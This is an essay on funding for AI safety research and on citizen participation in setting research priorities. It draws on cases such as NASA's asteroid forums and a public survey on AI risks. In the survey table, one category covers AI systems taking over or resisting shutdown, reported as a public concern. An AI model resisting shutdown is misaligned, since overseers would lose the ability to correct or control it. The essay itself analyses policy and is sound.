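On the 2026 estimates Coefficient's share falls to 54%, but this figure is less reliable because the $1 billion is what Coefficient allocated to catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. In March Berger also warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically this year. The funders in the table are less varied than they appear, because the same two donors can fund several of them. Moskovitz provided $29.03 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and he and Tallinn both contributed to Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders.

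Government programmes are harder to add up. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million, but its backers also include philanthropists and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing resources it values at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year if spread evenly, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

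No comparable total exists for the AI companies' own safety research, which may well be larger than any of these programmes. Coefficient Giving competes for staff with companies where people working on safety can earn millions of dollars a year. If one company employed 100 such people at an average of $2 million, a hypothetical but not implausible figure, it would spend $200 million on pay alone, nearly half of what Coefficient gave to the whole field in 2025. Companies can also change these budgets on their own. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI, but it dissolved the team less than a year later.

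### Money that comes from AI companies

More philanthropic money will soon come from AI companies too. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns about a quarter of OpenAI. In the spring of 2026, when investors valued the company at around $850 billion, that stake was worth roughly $220 billion. The $250 million the foundation may give to AI safety this year is about 0.1% of that. Its programme covers more than catastrophic risks and includes biological and cyber defence, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. However, a co-founder of OpenAI runs the programme, outsiders cannot apply for safety grants, and by November the foundation had not published a list of the grants.

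Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The company went public on 19 November and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Forbes had estimated earlier in the year that each founder held about 1.8% of the shares. If they still did, the pledges would be worth

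7 × 0.018 × 0.8 × $1,750 billion ≈ $176 billion.

The true figure is probably lower, because issuing new shares dilutes existing holdings. The pledges are not legally binding, and nobody knows how much of the money would go to AI safety. But even 1% of it would be more than four times what Coefficient gave to the field in 2025.

Critics expect this money to favour research that AI companies find useful over regulation, public campaigns or efforts to stop those companies from building more powerful systems. This is so far only a prediction, and employees of AI companies may also know better than most people which dangers are real. Still, the incentive is clear, because a foundation whose endowment consists of one company's shares loses money if its grantees persuade a legislature to restrict that company. Its trustees could sincerely find such proposals less convincing than others for that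 reason.

Some funders have adopted rules to limit financial conflicts of interest. When Coefficient invests in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies, it and Good Ventures by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in the policies they fund. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. These rules address donors' financial interests but not their moral outlooks.

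### Cremer and Kemp's case for democracy

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) is mainly about donors' outlooks. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at centres in Oxford and Cambridge that study existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of permanent ruin for humanity's prospects. Tallinn had co-founded the Cambridge centre, and Open Philanthropy had given the Oxford centre more than $14 million.

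"Democratising Risk" describes the dominant outlook in existential risk studies as a "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines the belief that humans should explore becoming something beyond human, a form of utilitarianism that seeks the largest possible total well-being, and the view that effects on the distant future should often decide what people do now. Few people hold even one of these beliefs. In one survey of philosophers, fewer than a quarter accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

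Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular outlook can be right, but they object to this one entering the analysis unnoticed. Under the original definition of existential risk, a billion years of sustainable, equal living without major new technology counts as a catastrophe, as extinction does. Someone who does not share the outlook would rank the risks differently. The outlook can also affect what researchers recommend. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who considers AI the largest existential risk of the next century but supports research into safe advanced AI instead of delaying or stopping its development.

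Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for making both the research and the decisions more democratic. One is that humanity's survival is a common project, so anyone who wants to exclude some people's views needs a compelling reason. This argument is persuasive, but it does not establish who should control a particular budget.

They also argue that democracy produces better judgements, relying on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a varied group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of individually stronger ones who all think alike. *Doing EA Better*, an anonymous critique from inside the effective altruism movement, similarly warns that a homogeneous, hierarchical community has blind spots. But the problem-solvers in Hong and Page's model all want the same thing and can recognise a better solution. Their result therefore supports mixed research teams more than a vote on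 priorities, where people disagree about what they want.

Cremer and Kemp's last reason is that democracy limits harm. Citizens would be unlikely to agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a slightly better chance of a magnificent distant future, but the techno-utopian approach could in principle recommend it. Cremer and Kemp also point out that democracies prevent famines and that voters are often more cautious than their governments. The argument is strong for policies that would burden everyone, which they want citizens' assemblies to examine before anyone adopts them. It is weaker for research, because a study of deceptive AI models doesn't harm anyone just because it is unpopular.

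The paper's reception gave some evidence of funders' influence. Cremer reported that senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending donors. Staff at several funders, including Open Philanthropy, replied publicly that such criticism would not count against anyone, and there is no reason to doubt them. But even if the scholars' fear was mistaken, it affected how they treated a colleague's work, so a funder that supplies most of a field's money can discourage dissent without meaning to.

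### Would a citizens' assembly spend the money better?

In an online forum debate about what the paper would mean in practice, one critic asked whether Open Philanthropy should convene a global citizens' assembly and let it allocate the money by majority vote. He considered this an unwelcome consequence of the paper's argument, and predicted that funding for work on AI safety, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would fall dramatically. Cremer answered that the paper never proposed replacing experts with citizens. Many countries have held citizens' assemblies on climate change without meaning them to replace the scientists who assess the evidence.

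Other readers took the thought experiment more seriously than the critic did. One pointed out that his prediction rested on intuition, and that he treated the existing allocation as the correct answer when judging the assembly. If the arguments for worrying about AI are good, briefed citizens should find at least some of them convincing. The critic said he would be interested in the result but thought Open Philanthropy's money too valuable to spend on finding out. That is a reasonable objection to handing over the entire budget, but a weak objection to a trial with a small part of it.

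Another reader, who had defended the paper against some of these attacks, thought that democratic methods would fail to allocate funding well because they would miss neglected problems. Problems are often neglected because most people have not heard of them or do not care about them. In 2015, for example, an assembly was unlikely to ask for research on controlling advanced AI. But the public's neglect of a problem before it hears the evidence shows little about what it would choose afterwards. Drug companies neglected leishmaniasis because the patients were poor, and an assembly that heard about those patients might well have paid for research. The objection is right that assemblies are bad at finding obscure problems, which somebody has to discover before anyone can brief citizens about them.

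The same reader thought that democratic funding would rule out long shots. Some philanthropists expect most of their grants to fail and hope that a few will do enough good to make up for the rest, but a majority may never back a project that seems likely to fail. This is a fair criticism of majority voting on individual grants, but a group can divide money in other ways, as the S-process does. An assembly of 100 people with $10 million could split into ten groups, each directing $1 million. A speculative theory would then need the support of one group instead of 51 people. The assembly could also vote only on how to divide the money between risks, and leave the choice of projects to specialists.

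Another reader defended the existing arrangement by arguing that people with different moral outlooks do better by specialising. Suppose two groups each value full control of their favourite field at 10 and full control of the other group's field at 2. Each group gets 5 + 1 = 6 if they share both fields equally, but 10 if they specialise.

The bargain fails if one group's field does more than 4 units of harm to the other group, which a policy such as worldwide surveillance could easily do. The reader who proposed specialisation replied that a group can dominate a small research field without dominating politics, where many other interests have a say. This is somewhat reassuring, but politicians can choose only among options that somebody has developed.

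The case for specialisation also depends on every outlook having a field and the money to run it. A group that cares most about discrimination by AI, but has no billionaire funder, may get nothing from the bargain while the others get 10 each. The total satisfaction of the groups with money is then a poor measure of the arrangement's fairness.

A separate dispute concerned who has a claim on the donors' money. In a discussion of *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, one commenter argued that the community does own part of it. Some people gave up high salaries to work on the movement's priorities while others earned or raised the money to fund that work, and he thought this trade gave the workers a stake in the funds. Even if he is right, his argument would extend control only to researchers and organisers. People who have never heard of effective altruism made no such trade,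 but they may still suffer if research goes to the wrong problem.

### Private giving and public authority

The simplest defence of the donors is Keren's point that the money is theirs to spend. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political scientist Rob Reich denies that this defence is sufficient when the gifts are very large. He regards big philanthropy as an exercise of power that deserves scrutiny as well as gratitude. Unlike companies and politicians, foundations have no customers or voters to lose if they serve people badly. In the United States, the public also helps pay for the gifts through tax relief. If a donor in a 35% tax bracket deducts a gift of $100 million in full, the government collects $35 million less.

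Reich nevertheless defends foundations, arguing that they can make discoveries. Companies need profits and politicians need results before the next election, so both tend to avoid experiments that may take decades and will often fail. Foundations can pay for them. If an experiment succeeds, its backers can present it to the public, which then decides through its government whether to adopt it more widely.

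Early funding for AI safety fits this description well. Donors paid for research that few governments or companies wanted in 2015, and several governments have since set up their own institutes. But the second half of Reich's argument requires a public that can adopt the successful experiments and reject the others. One philanthropic organisation supplies around 70% of the listed money, so it is doing more than running experiments for others to judge. The best response may be to increase public funding rather than reduce private funding, because the research is useful and there is little of it compared with work on making AI more capable.

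In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that even generous and effective gifts can damage equality between citizens by letting donors substitute their own judgement for other people's on matters those people are entitled to decide. On this view, a donor who chose exactly the research an informed public would have chosen might still have wronged the public by choosing on its behalf. This is almost the reverse of Kitcher's standard, which an agenda can meet without anyone having consulted the public.

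Saunders-Hastings's argument is strongest where research will shape rules that everyone must obey, and weakest where a donor pays a mathematician to try out a theory. It also gives funders a reason to loosen their control, for instance through long grants with few conditions. Coefficient could go further and let citizens who have been briefed on the subject direct 5% of its AI budget. Based on 2025 figures, that would be about $20 million, twice what Schmidt Sciences gave to AI safety that year. The donors would still choose the sum and the question, and they could end the experiment at any time, so citizens would be deciding by invitation. They can have a right to decide only over money that is already public.

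## How citizens have been given a part in choosing research

Public bodies have involved lay people in decisions about science since at least the late 1980s, when the Danish Board of Technology pioneered the consensus conference. At these conferences, a small panel of citizens questioned experts about a technology and then wrote down its conclusions. Such exercises are now called participatory technology assessment. They are structured forums in which briefed citizens weigh options for a technology or research programme before anyone decides. Most have dealt with one technology at a time, and only a few have touched on which problems scientists should study.

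### What the organisers decide

The wording of the question put to citizens limits their answers. For example, citizens asked which of two spacecraft an agency should build can't easily answer that it should build neither. Organisers recruit participants either by drawing names at random or by advertising. Advertising is simpler, but people who answer an advertisement about space tend to be interested in space already. Organisers can use census figures to correct an imbalance in age or schooling, but they can't do this for interest in the forum's subject, because no census records it.

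Preparing the briefing is awkward because the agency paying for a forum often knows the subject best but also has the most to lose from a critical verdict. One remedy is for outsiders to write the briefing and for both the agency and its critics to check it. During the discussion, facilitators keep talkative members from taking over, and experts answer questions but don't vote.

Organisers also have to combine people's views, and the method can change the outcome. At two forums held for NASA in 2014, participants chose between three plans for Mars. *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) reports that 48% wanted astronauts to orbit the planet without landing, 35% wanted a permanent settlement and 17% wanted a short visit to the surface. Orbiting won, although 52% had voted for plans that would have put people on Mars. A runoff between the top two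 might have produced a different winner.

Last, someone has to decide whether the sponsor may ignore the result, must answer it in public, or must carry it out. NASA, like most sponsors, was free to ignore everything citizens told it.

### The asteroid forums of November 2014

NASA's forums dealt with a rare catastrophe and with technical ways of preventing it. In 2013 the agency's Asteroid Initiative had two parts. One aimed to find every asteroid that threatened people and to work out what to do about it. The other, the Asteroid Redirect Mission, would put an asteroid, or a boulder from one, into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to study. When NASA asked outsiders for ideas, ECAST, a network of universities, science museums and policy researchers, offered to run citizens' forums. Mahmud Farooque of ECAST and Jason Kessler, who ran the asteroid programme at NASA, recall in *How Would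 You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) that ECAST proposed a pilot for under $200,000.

The project nearly failed over how to frame its questions. ECAST's social scientists began with broad questions about the whole initiative, and some NASA managers took these as a challenge to the redirect mission, which already divided scientists. Kessler's team decided to discuss how to capture an asteroid and leave out the reasons for doing it. NASA's cooperation probably depended on this decision, but it meant that citizens chose between two designs for the mission without voting on whether it was worth the money.

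ECAST advertised for participants through press releases, social media and Craigslist, and offered each one $100. It received 286 applications in Phoenix and 180 in Boston. People aged 65 or over made up 17.7% of the population of Massachusetts but only 4.1% of the Boston applicants, so the organisers gave preference to older people and other groups with few applicants. They gave low priority to people who worked on space or belonged to space advocacy groups, because NASA already knew their views and other participants might defer to them. The organisers' counts of how many people came range from 183 to 186. Participants were fairly representative of their states, except that people who had left school without a diploma were underrepresented. An open online forum drew only 32 active participants, too few for Tomblin and colleagues to analyse.

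Museum staff wrote the briefing papers using NASA documents and other sources, and NASA managers reviewed the outlines. Participants received the papers a few days before the event. On the day, they watched a 40-minute planetarium show and then a short video before each of four sessions. They sat at tables of six to eight with a trained facilitator. For 20 minutes of each session they could send questions to NASA experts, whose answers appeared on a screen for the whole room. This worked well for clearing up technical confusion, but the experts all came from the agency whose plans the citizens were judging. Including a scientist who opposed the redirect mission would have been useful.

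In the first session, on finding asteroids, about 88% of participants voted for a space telescope, 8% for more telescopes on the ground and 4% for keeping the existing system. The space telescope would cost several hundred million dollars, and Tomblin and colleagues could not tell how much the price had affected the vote. Nobody had asked the participants what they would give up to pay for it. The result is therefore decent evidence that they wanted better detection, but little evidence of how they would have ranked it against other research.

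In the second session, participants considered four ways to defend the planet. Civil defence means warning people and preparing for the impact. A gravity tractor is a spacecraft that flies beside an asteroid for years, slowly pulling it off course with its gravity. A kinetic impactor rams the asteroid, and a nuclear blast deflects or destroys it. Participants voted on these options, or on doing nothing, in a series of imagined emergencies. Everyone considered an asteroid four years away. Half then considered one that could devastate a continent in 20 years, and the other half a "planet-killer". They could choose several options, so the percentages in each row of the table add up to more than 100.

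| Threat | Civil defence | Gravity tractor | Kinetic impactor | Nuclear blast | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–100 m wide, in 4 years, 25% chance of impact | 72.3% | not offered | 62.0% | 41.0% | 6.0% |
| 25–100 m wide, in 4 years, 75% chance | 75.5% | not offered | 66.8% | 56.8% | 3.8% |
| 500 m–1 km wide, in 4 years, 75% chance | 60.6% | not offered | 41.8% | 85.8% | 4.9% |
| Continental damage, in 20 years, 10% chance | 44.4% | 43.3% | 48.9% | 41.1% | 21.1% |
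| Continental damage, in 20 years, 50% chance | 43.3% | 47.8% | 60.0% | 73.3% | 2.2% |
| Planet-killer, in 20 years, 10% chance | 40.4% | 25.5% | 47.8% | 70.2% | 6.4% |
| Planet-killer, in 50–100 years, 10% chance | 24.5% | 40.4% | 42.6% | 39.4% | 14.9% |
| Average of all ten scenarios (for the gravity tractor, of the six long-term ones) | 52.7% | 35.1% | 53.5% | 62.3% | 6.8% |

Support for a nuclear blast rose from 41% to 57% when the chance of a small asteroid hitting Earth rose from 25% to 75%, and to 86% when the asteroid was about ten times as wide. Some participants refused the nuclear option even against a planet-killing asteroid, while others chose it every time. David Gamez, who took part in Phoenix, remembers that he worried about fallout while the rest of his table wanted to "nuke this thing", and that he gradually came to agree with them.

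The nuclear blast was the most popular option on average across the ten scenarios, but this average depends on which emergencies the organisers invented. The nuclear blast came first in five scenarios, civil defence in three and the kinetic impactor in two. If the organisers had included a few more small asteroids, civil defence would have come first overall. The gravity tractor's figures are also doubtful, because in several scenarios it was not on the ballot and participants had to write it in under "other". An agency could use these votes to learn when people would accept a nuclear launch, but it would be unwise to read them as a ranking of research projects.

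The participants also voted on who should take charge, again with more than one choice allowed. Support for private industry fell from 35% in the session on detection to 10% after they had considered an asteroid arriving in four years. Support for an international consortium that included NASA rose from 57% to 62%, and reached 76% among those considering damage to a continent. One participant later recalled that every table had wanted NASA to do the job, and Farooque remembers a shift towards a consortium led by NASA. The votes don't match these recollections. Support for a partnership led by the United States fell from 61% to between 50% and 56%, and support for NASA working alone never exceeded 18% once participants were considering an impact.

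NASA was choosing between two designs for the redirect mission. Option A would capture a whole asteroid about 10 metres across in an inflatable bag, and option B would pick up a boulder from the surface of a much larger one. Option B won with 76% of the votes. Its supporters thought it relied on better-proven technology and would teach NASA more about defending the planet. Support for option B was 91% in Boston but 62% in Phoenix, so a single forum would have given NASA a poor idea of how strong the preference was.

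ECAST delivered these results on 1 December 2014, and NASA chose option B the following March. In Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its Asteroid Initiative*, a commentator who had co-written a paper with one of ECAST's founders congratulated NASA on a decision it could now call "socially robust". Kessler, however, says the votes were not among the formal criteria, though NASA's leaders asked for a summary. Lindley Johnson, the planetary defence officer, had expected citizens to choose option B because he thought it was the logical choice. He says their support was not the deciding factor but may have pushed the decision "over the threshold". Since the citizens agreed with him, nobody can know what NASA would have done if 76% had preferred option A.

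The Asteroid Initiative ended in 2017, and NASA held no more of these forums. In 2022 NASA tested a kinetic impactor by crashing a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos, but Farooque and Kessler do not claim that the forums led to the test. Kessler thinks NASA's forums happened because his programme had a budget, support from the top and instructions to work with unusual partners, and because somebody inside the agency was willing to take the risk. Farooque says other federal agencies have since paid for larger forums but have not used them to make decisions about their programmes.

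### Questions from patients

NASA's participants chose among options that engineers had already drawn up. The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative, starts earlier by asking patients, carers and clinicians what they would like researchers to find out. It works through partnerships, each usually devoted to one condition or type of care, such as eczema or stroke. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* explains that the partnerships organise and fund themselves and may not take commercial money. There have been more than 200, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*.

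Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) describe the method in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*. A partnership first runs an open survey. An information specialist merges similar questions and checks them against recent systematic reviews, which pool all the reliable evidence on a treatment. The partnership drops any question that a review has already answered. Patients, carers and clinicians then vote, usually online over a month or two, to cut the list to at most 30 questions.

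Patients and professionals choose the final ten questions at a workshop. They rank the questions in small groups that include both, the organisers add up the rankings, and the participants move to new groups and rank again, starting from the combined order. After up to three rounds, they all meet to agree on the list. Changing groups gives a patient with an unusual concern several chances to persuade people and makes it harder for one forceful doctor to decide the outcome.

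Crowe and colleagues compared the first 14 partnerships' priorities with clinical trials registered between 2003 and 2012 that were recruiting in Britain. They counted the treatments mentioned in 149 priorities and in random samples of 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial trials. The table uses the corrected figures they published six months later.

| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
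|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Everything else, including exercise, education, diet, and psychological and social care | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Drug companies can be expected to test drugs, but charities and public bodies have no product to sell, so the difference between 18% and 37% is more informative. Part of that difference may come from the method, which leaves out questions that earlier trials have answered. Suppose patients ask 100 questions about drugs and 100 about other treatments, and earlier trials have answered 60 of the first group and 20 of the second. The list would then have 40 questions about drugs and 80 about other treatments, so drugs would make up only a third of it, although patients asked about them just as often. The list would still be a fair guide to where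 new answers are needed.

Drug trials are also easier to design than trials of, say, psychological therapy, so researchers may have chosen them for that reason as well as out of habit. The trials ran during the same years as the partnerships, so we can't tell from the comparison whether researchers responded to the lists. Some researchers did respond. The asthma partnership put breathing exercises on its list, and a funder then paid for a trial of them. The chair of a national group of lung researchers said the subject would never have come up without the patients.

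Crowe and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of British trials, which suggests that a funder can widen an agenda without consulting the public directly. The Medical Research Council and medical charities mostly chose among proposals that researchers sent them. Most of their trials tested drugs, and most were for cancer or heart disease. Health departments and the National Health Service more often named a problem and then invited proposals. Their trials covered many more kinds of treatment and a much wider range of illnesses.

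No funder has to follow a James Lind list, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a funder has followed one. Large health funders in Britain, Canada and the United States do not appear to report what share of their research addresses patients' priorities, according to *Identifying Common Patient‐Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care*. Measuring that share is feasible for a single field. *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance* (Bish, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) set out to map British grants for childhood cancer against the 23 priorities that children, families and professionals had chosen. Funders could do the same for their own grants every year and publish the results.

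### A call for proposals and a national agenda

Britain also has a standing, government-funded programme for public dialogue on science and technology, called Sciencewise, which dates from 2004. Its director describes it in *Sciencewise bringing the public voice into science and policy making* (Weeks, 2026). One of the clearest British attempts to let citizens influence research funding came in 2008, when the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council was planning to fund nanotechnology for health care, which uses materials and devices on the scale of molecules. Before writing the call for proposals, the council held public workshops on several possible uses, including early diagnosis and targeted drug delivery. Participants liked technologies that would help people look after their own health. They were warier of devices that would diagnose and treat illness automatically, because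 these took the decision away from the patient. The council considered their views alongside advice from researchers when it settled the call.

The timing was sensible. The council had already chosen the field, so the citizens had concrete possibilities to discuss. Because researchers had not yet written their proposals, the citizens did not have to judge whether a particular chemist's method would work. But they had no say in whether nanotechnology deserved the money more than, say, nursing research.

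The Dutch National Research Agenda of 2015 had a far wider scope. Its organisers invited anyone in the Netherlands to submit questions for science and received about 11,700. Panels of scientists sorted these into 140 broader questions, which the organisers later grouped into 25 "routes" through related subjects. The government has since attached a funding programme to the agenda.

The Dutch agenda was not a mini-public, because nobody drew the participants by lot, briefed them or asked them to listen to one another. In Kitcher's terms, people contributed preferences without being tutored and without hearing what others needed. Researchers could also submit questions about their own work. Each of the 140 questions stood for more than 80 submissions on average, which gave the people who sorted them a great deal of influence. A question about one family's rare disease might survive only as part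 of a broad question about health. The public supplied the questions but did not decide how much money each subject should get.

### Advice, reserved money and binding votes

Some mayors already set aside a share of city spending for priorities that residents choose, as Ruphy mentions in *Toward More Inclusive Science*. A research funder can commit itself to citizens' choices in the same way, by reserving part of its budget for the research they choose. Citizens would gain real power over that part, and a poor decision would not affect the rest.

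Reserving part of a budget for citizens to allocate may not increase funding for the subjects they choose, though. Suppose a health agency with a $100 million budget spends $10 million on physiotherapy research. It then reserves $5 million for a citizens' panel, which gives all of it to physiotherapy. If the agency cuts its own physiotherapy spending to $5 million, the total is still $10 million. This could happen unintentionally if staff felt that physiotherapy was now well funded. To prevent it, the agency would have to publish its spending on each subject before and after the panel's decision, and explain any cut.

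Giving a panel control of the entire budget would avoid this problem but create a more serious one, because voters could not hold the panel accountable. They can remove a minister who neglects cancer research, but a panel of 100 strangers disbands after two weekends. An elected legislature could delegate some of its authority to a panel, but would presumably want to keep the power to take it back.

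A duty to reply is a middle option between purely advisory forums and binding votes. A funding agency could reject what citizens recommend, but it would have to say so publicly and give its reasons. NASA had no such duty in 2014, which is partly why the evidence of its forums' influence now depends on officials' memories. Replying takes little effort, and it exposes the agency to criticism from scientists and legislators as well as from the participants. For a first attempt, this seems better than a binding vote because the agency and the public can find out whether the forum's advice is good before anyone has to follow it.

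In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues for stronger public control of research. Scientists' judgements about what is significant and useful affect which options politicians have. Pamuk therefore wants to change how governments fund research as well as how they use its results, and she is willing to restrict research into dangerous new technologies. She also proposes a "science court", in which experts who disagree argue their cases in front of citizens. A science court would have suited the NASA forums, where the sponsor's own experts answered all the technical questions. The main risk is that two equally skilled advocates can make a lopsided dispute look balanced.

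### Whole agendas and the campaigns to open them

Ruphy writes that public participation in setting the main priorities of national science remains "largely programmatic", meaning that people propose it far more often than they do it. Citizens help with research in other ways. Volunteers collect data for astronomers, patients with AIDS helped improve the study of their disease, and communities near a polluted lake may work with scientists on a question of their own. Ruphy points out that none of this gives the public a say in what a country's science should be for. National research councils rarely have a place for ordinary citizens, and existing forums mostly examine a single technology each.

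The size of a research agenda makes it hard for a citizen panel to discuss. NASA's participants spent 90 minutes on four ways to stop an asteroid. At that rate, a panel would need 210 hours, or more than five working weeks, to discuss the 140 questions on the Dutch agenda. It could instead divide money between broad fields such as health and energy, but its members would have little idea what the next million dollars would buy in either.

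Ruphy identifies other difficulties that a longer meeting would not remove. Citizens already have elected representatives, and nobody has settled how a panel's choices should fit with theirs. Science is also international, so a country that follows its own citizens' priorities may duplicate work done abroad or neglect its part in a shared project. Many scientists also dislike the idea of citizens setting priorities. In 2014 the chemist John Cadogan and 41 other Fellows of the Royal Society complained that politicians would rather announce programmes on energy or health than let researchers follow their curiosity. Scientists who resent priorities set by ministers are unlikely to welcome a list from a citizens' panel.

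Several American scholars are trying to overcome this resistance. The sociologist Jenny Reardon and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, lead a two-year initiative called The Public's Science. The Institute for Advanced Study's *The Public’s Science* reports on a workshop in December 2025, where more than 40 participants discussed how to give affected communities real influence over research agendas. They wanted enforceable rules and shared power over decisions, and some suggested giving groups outside science a legal right to oversee research that involves their communities. They also proposed combining public, philanthropic and industry money for projects that no single sector would pay for, though some feared that this would give companies even more influence. Committees will turn these ideas into detailed recommendations, according to UC Santa Cruz's *‘The Public’s Science’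 initiative seeks to reimagine the science research ecosystem*.

Half a dozen private foundations and institutes help pay for the initiative, so for now donors are financing the campaign to make research accountable to the public. Rob Reich would probably call this a good use of philanthropy, but it suggests that little public money is available for such work.

Farooque has a narrower plan, which grew partly out of the asteroid forums. In *The Wrong Gatekeeper*, a 2026 essay from CSPO, a research centre at Arizona State University, he responds to the White House budget office's proposal to give political appointees the final decision on research grants. He thinks the administration has noticed a real problem, because scientific institutions have often treated some contested values as neutral and others as political interference. But he thinks appointees would only replace one group's values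 with another's, and the priorities could then change with every president. He proposes that scientists judge the quality of research, Congress define its public purposes, and citizens deliberate about the disputed values.

In practice this means a permanent federal unit for participatory technology assessment, which would design forums for agencies, train their staff and keep the results. It would address Kessler's complaint that NASA's experiment depended on a few well-placed enthusiasts. Farooque sees little need for citizens' panels in theoretical mathematics, and a much greater need where research carries public risks or benefits some people at others' expense. Even there, citizens would help set the direction of whole programmes and leave individual projects to reviewers.

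In a 2026 commentary in Nature, he and colleagues from several countries also recommended involving citizens in research, opening advisory bodies to public participation, and greatly expanding the staff and institutions that make such work possible. They asked scientists to be candid about the values behind their advice and to advise governments of every political colour.

Participants in the December workshop raised the best objection to their own programme, that the people who gain influence may be those who already have powerful allies. Their example was the "Make America Healthy Again" movement. Its supporters, who include critics of childhood vaccination, are now more likely to influence federal health research than campaigners for action on climate change. A forum that chooses its members by lot is harder for an organised movement to capture than one that invites communities to come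 forward. But officials still choose the forum's question, and a government that wanted a particular answer could choose a question that favours it.

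## What the public has said when asked about AI risks

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans what would make AI safe for the public, and took their answers to OpenAI. Its report, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), describes the exercise, which is the closest precedent for letting the public help set priorities in AI safety. OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience": it would meet some of the participants and consider and respond to the results, but it did not promise to follow them.

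The organisers wanted to know which evaluations researchers should develop, an evaluation being a test of what a model does or how it affects people. They asked participants to complete a sentence about what they wanted to make sure of when it came to making AI safe. The organisers supplied 92 possible endings, for example that a model should not pretend to be human. Participants contributed another 44, for a total of 136. Participants saw two statements at a time and chose the one they preferred, and the survey software turned their choices into scores. Roughly,

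score = 100 × comparisons in which people chose the statement ÷ all comparisons that included it.

The highest score was 67, so participants preferred that statement about two times in three.

Choosing between two statements is easy, and it prevents people from calling everything important. But 136 statements form 9,180 pairs, so each participant can have seen only a small share of them. The scores also don't measure how strongly people felt. A statement that two-thirds of participants slightly prefer to the alternatives gets the same score as one that two-thirds consider vital.

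Moderators removed duplicates, insults, nonsense and statements that nobody could act on. They also removed one participant's statement that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. That view is coherent and some people hold it, but the other participants never had a chance to vote on it.

The Collective Intelligence Project sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores in each. The table shows the first nine.

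| Rank | Category | What the statements were about | Number of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | Human monitoring and control of AI systems | 5 |
| 2 | Understanding | Whether people know how the systems work | 5 |
| 3 | Governance | Regulation, accountability and openness | 32 |
| 4 | Misuse | Disinformation, scams, violence, weapons | 19 |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | Accuracy and reliability | 12 |
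| 6 | Advanced AI | Systems taking over or resisting shutdown | 10 |
| 7 | Ecosystem | Monopolies and races between developers | 6 |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | Unequal treatment of different groups | 14 |
| 9 | Social and economic | Jobs, inequality, democracy, the environment | 21 |

The top three categories all concerned how society should handle risks, and every category about a particular risk came lower. The organisers concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. Statements against regulation came last. These results are good evidence that participants wanted oversight, but weaker evidence of how they ranked the risks, because oversight is a way of dealing with all of them. Someone who fears cyberattacks most might still choose "sufficient regulations" over a statement about hate speech.

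Participants wrote all five of the top statements. The Citizens Foundation, the organisation behind the survey platform, argues in its 2023 account of the exercise, *AI Risk Prioritization*, that the public expanded the experts' agenda instead of merely approving it. Luck is unlikely to explain the result, since five statements drawn at random from the 136 would all come from participants only about once in 330 draws. But some of the winning statements had an advantage. One combined requests for fact-checking, detection of hate speech, detection of planned violence and refusal of harmful questions, so it could attract anyone who wanted any of these. Another was that AI should help people and not hurt them, which hardly anybody opposes. The top statement was more specific. The participant who wrote it wanted people to fully understand how AI models work, and called overreliance on something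 they don't understand "a huge concern".

Six participants who had volunteered for a further discussion then met OpenAI. One, who used ChatGPT every day, compared it to satellite navigation, which many people can no longer find their way without. She worried that people would stop forming their own opinions and saw herself "falling into that same trap". Another feared that AI would come to make better decisions than people, that governments would rely on it, and that people would lose control over their lives as a result. This fear of losing control gradually, with everyone's consent, would fit under either overreliance or advanced AI.

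OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need to evaluate overreliance more thoroughly. It mentioned work it was already doing but no new test, budget or deadline. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024) described the work of ten teams that had each received $100,000 from the company to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Many of the teams found that people's views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, which makes it hard to base a five-year research programme on a single survey. OpenAI also announced a "Collective Alignment" team to collect public views on how its models should behave. That work is useful, but it is different from asking the public which dangers researchers should study.

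### Findings that would change a research agenda

The finding on overreliance would change what researchers study. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended experiments comparing how often people believe the same false statement from a chatbot and from a person. It also recommended long-term studies of whether people who hand their thinking to AI lose the ability to do it themselves. The later study of clinicians' skill at detecting tumours is an example. A funder who took the finding seriously would hire more psychologists and specialists in how people use computers, since testing the model alone cannot show how it affects users.

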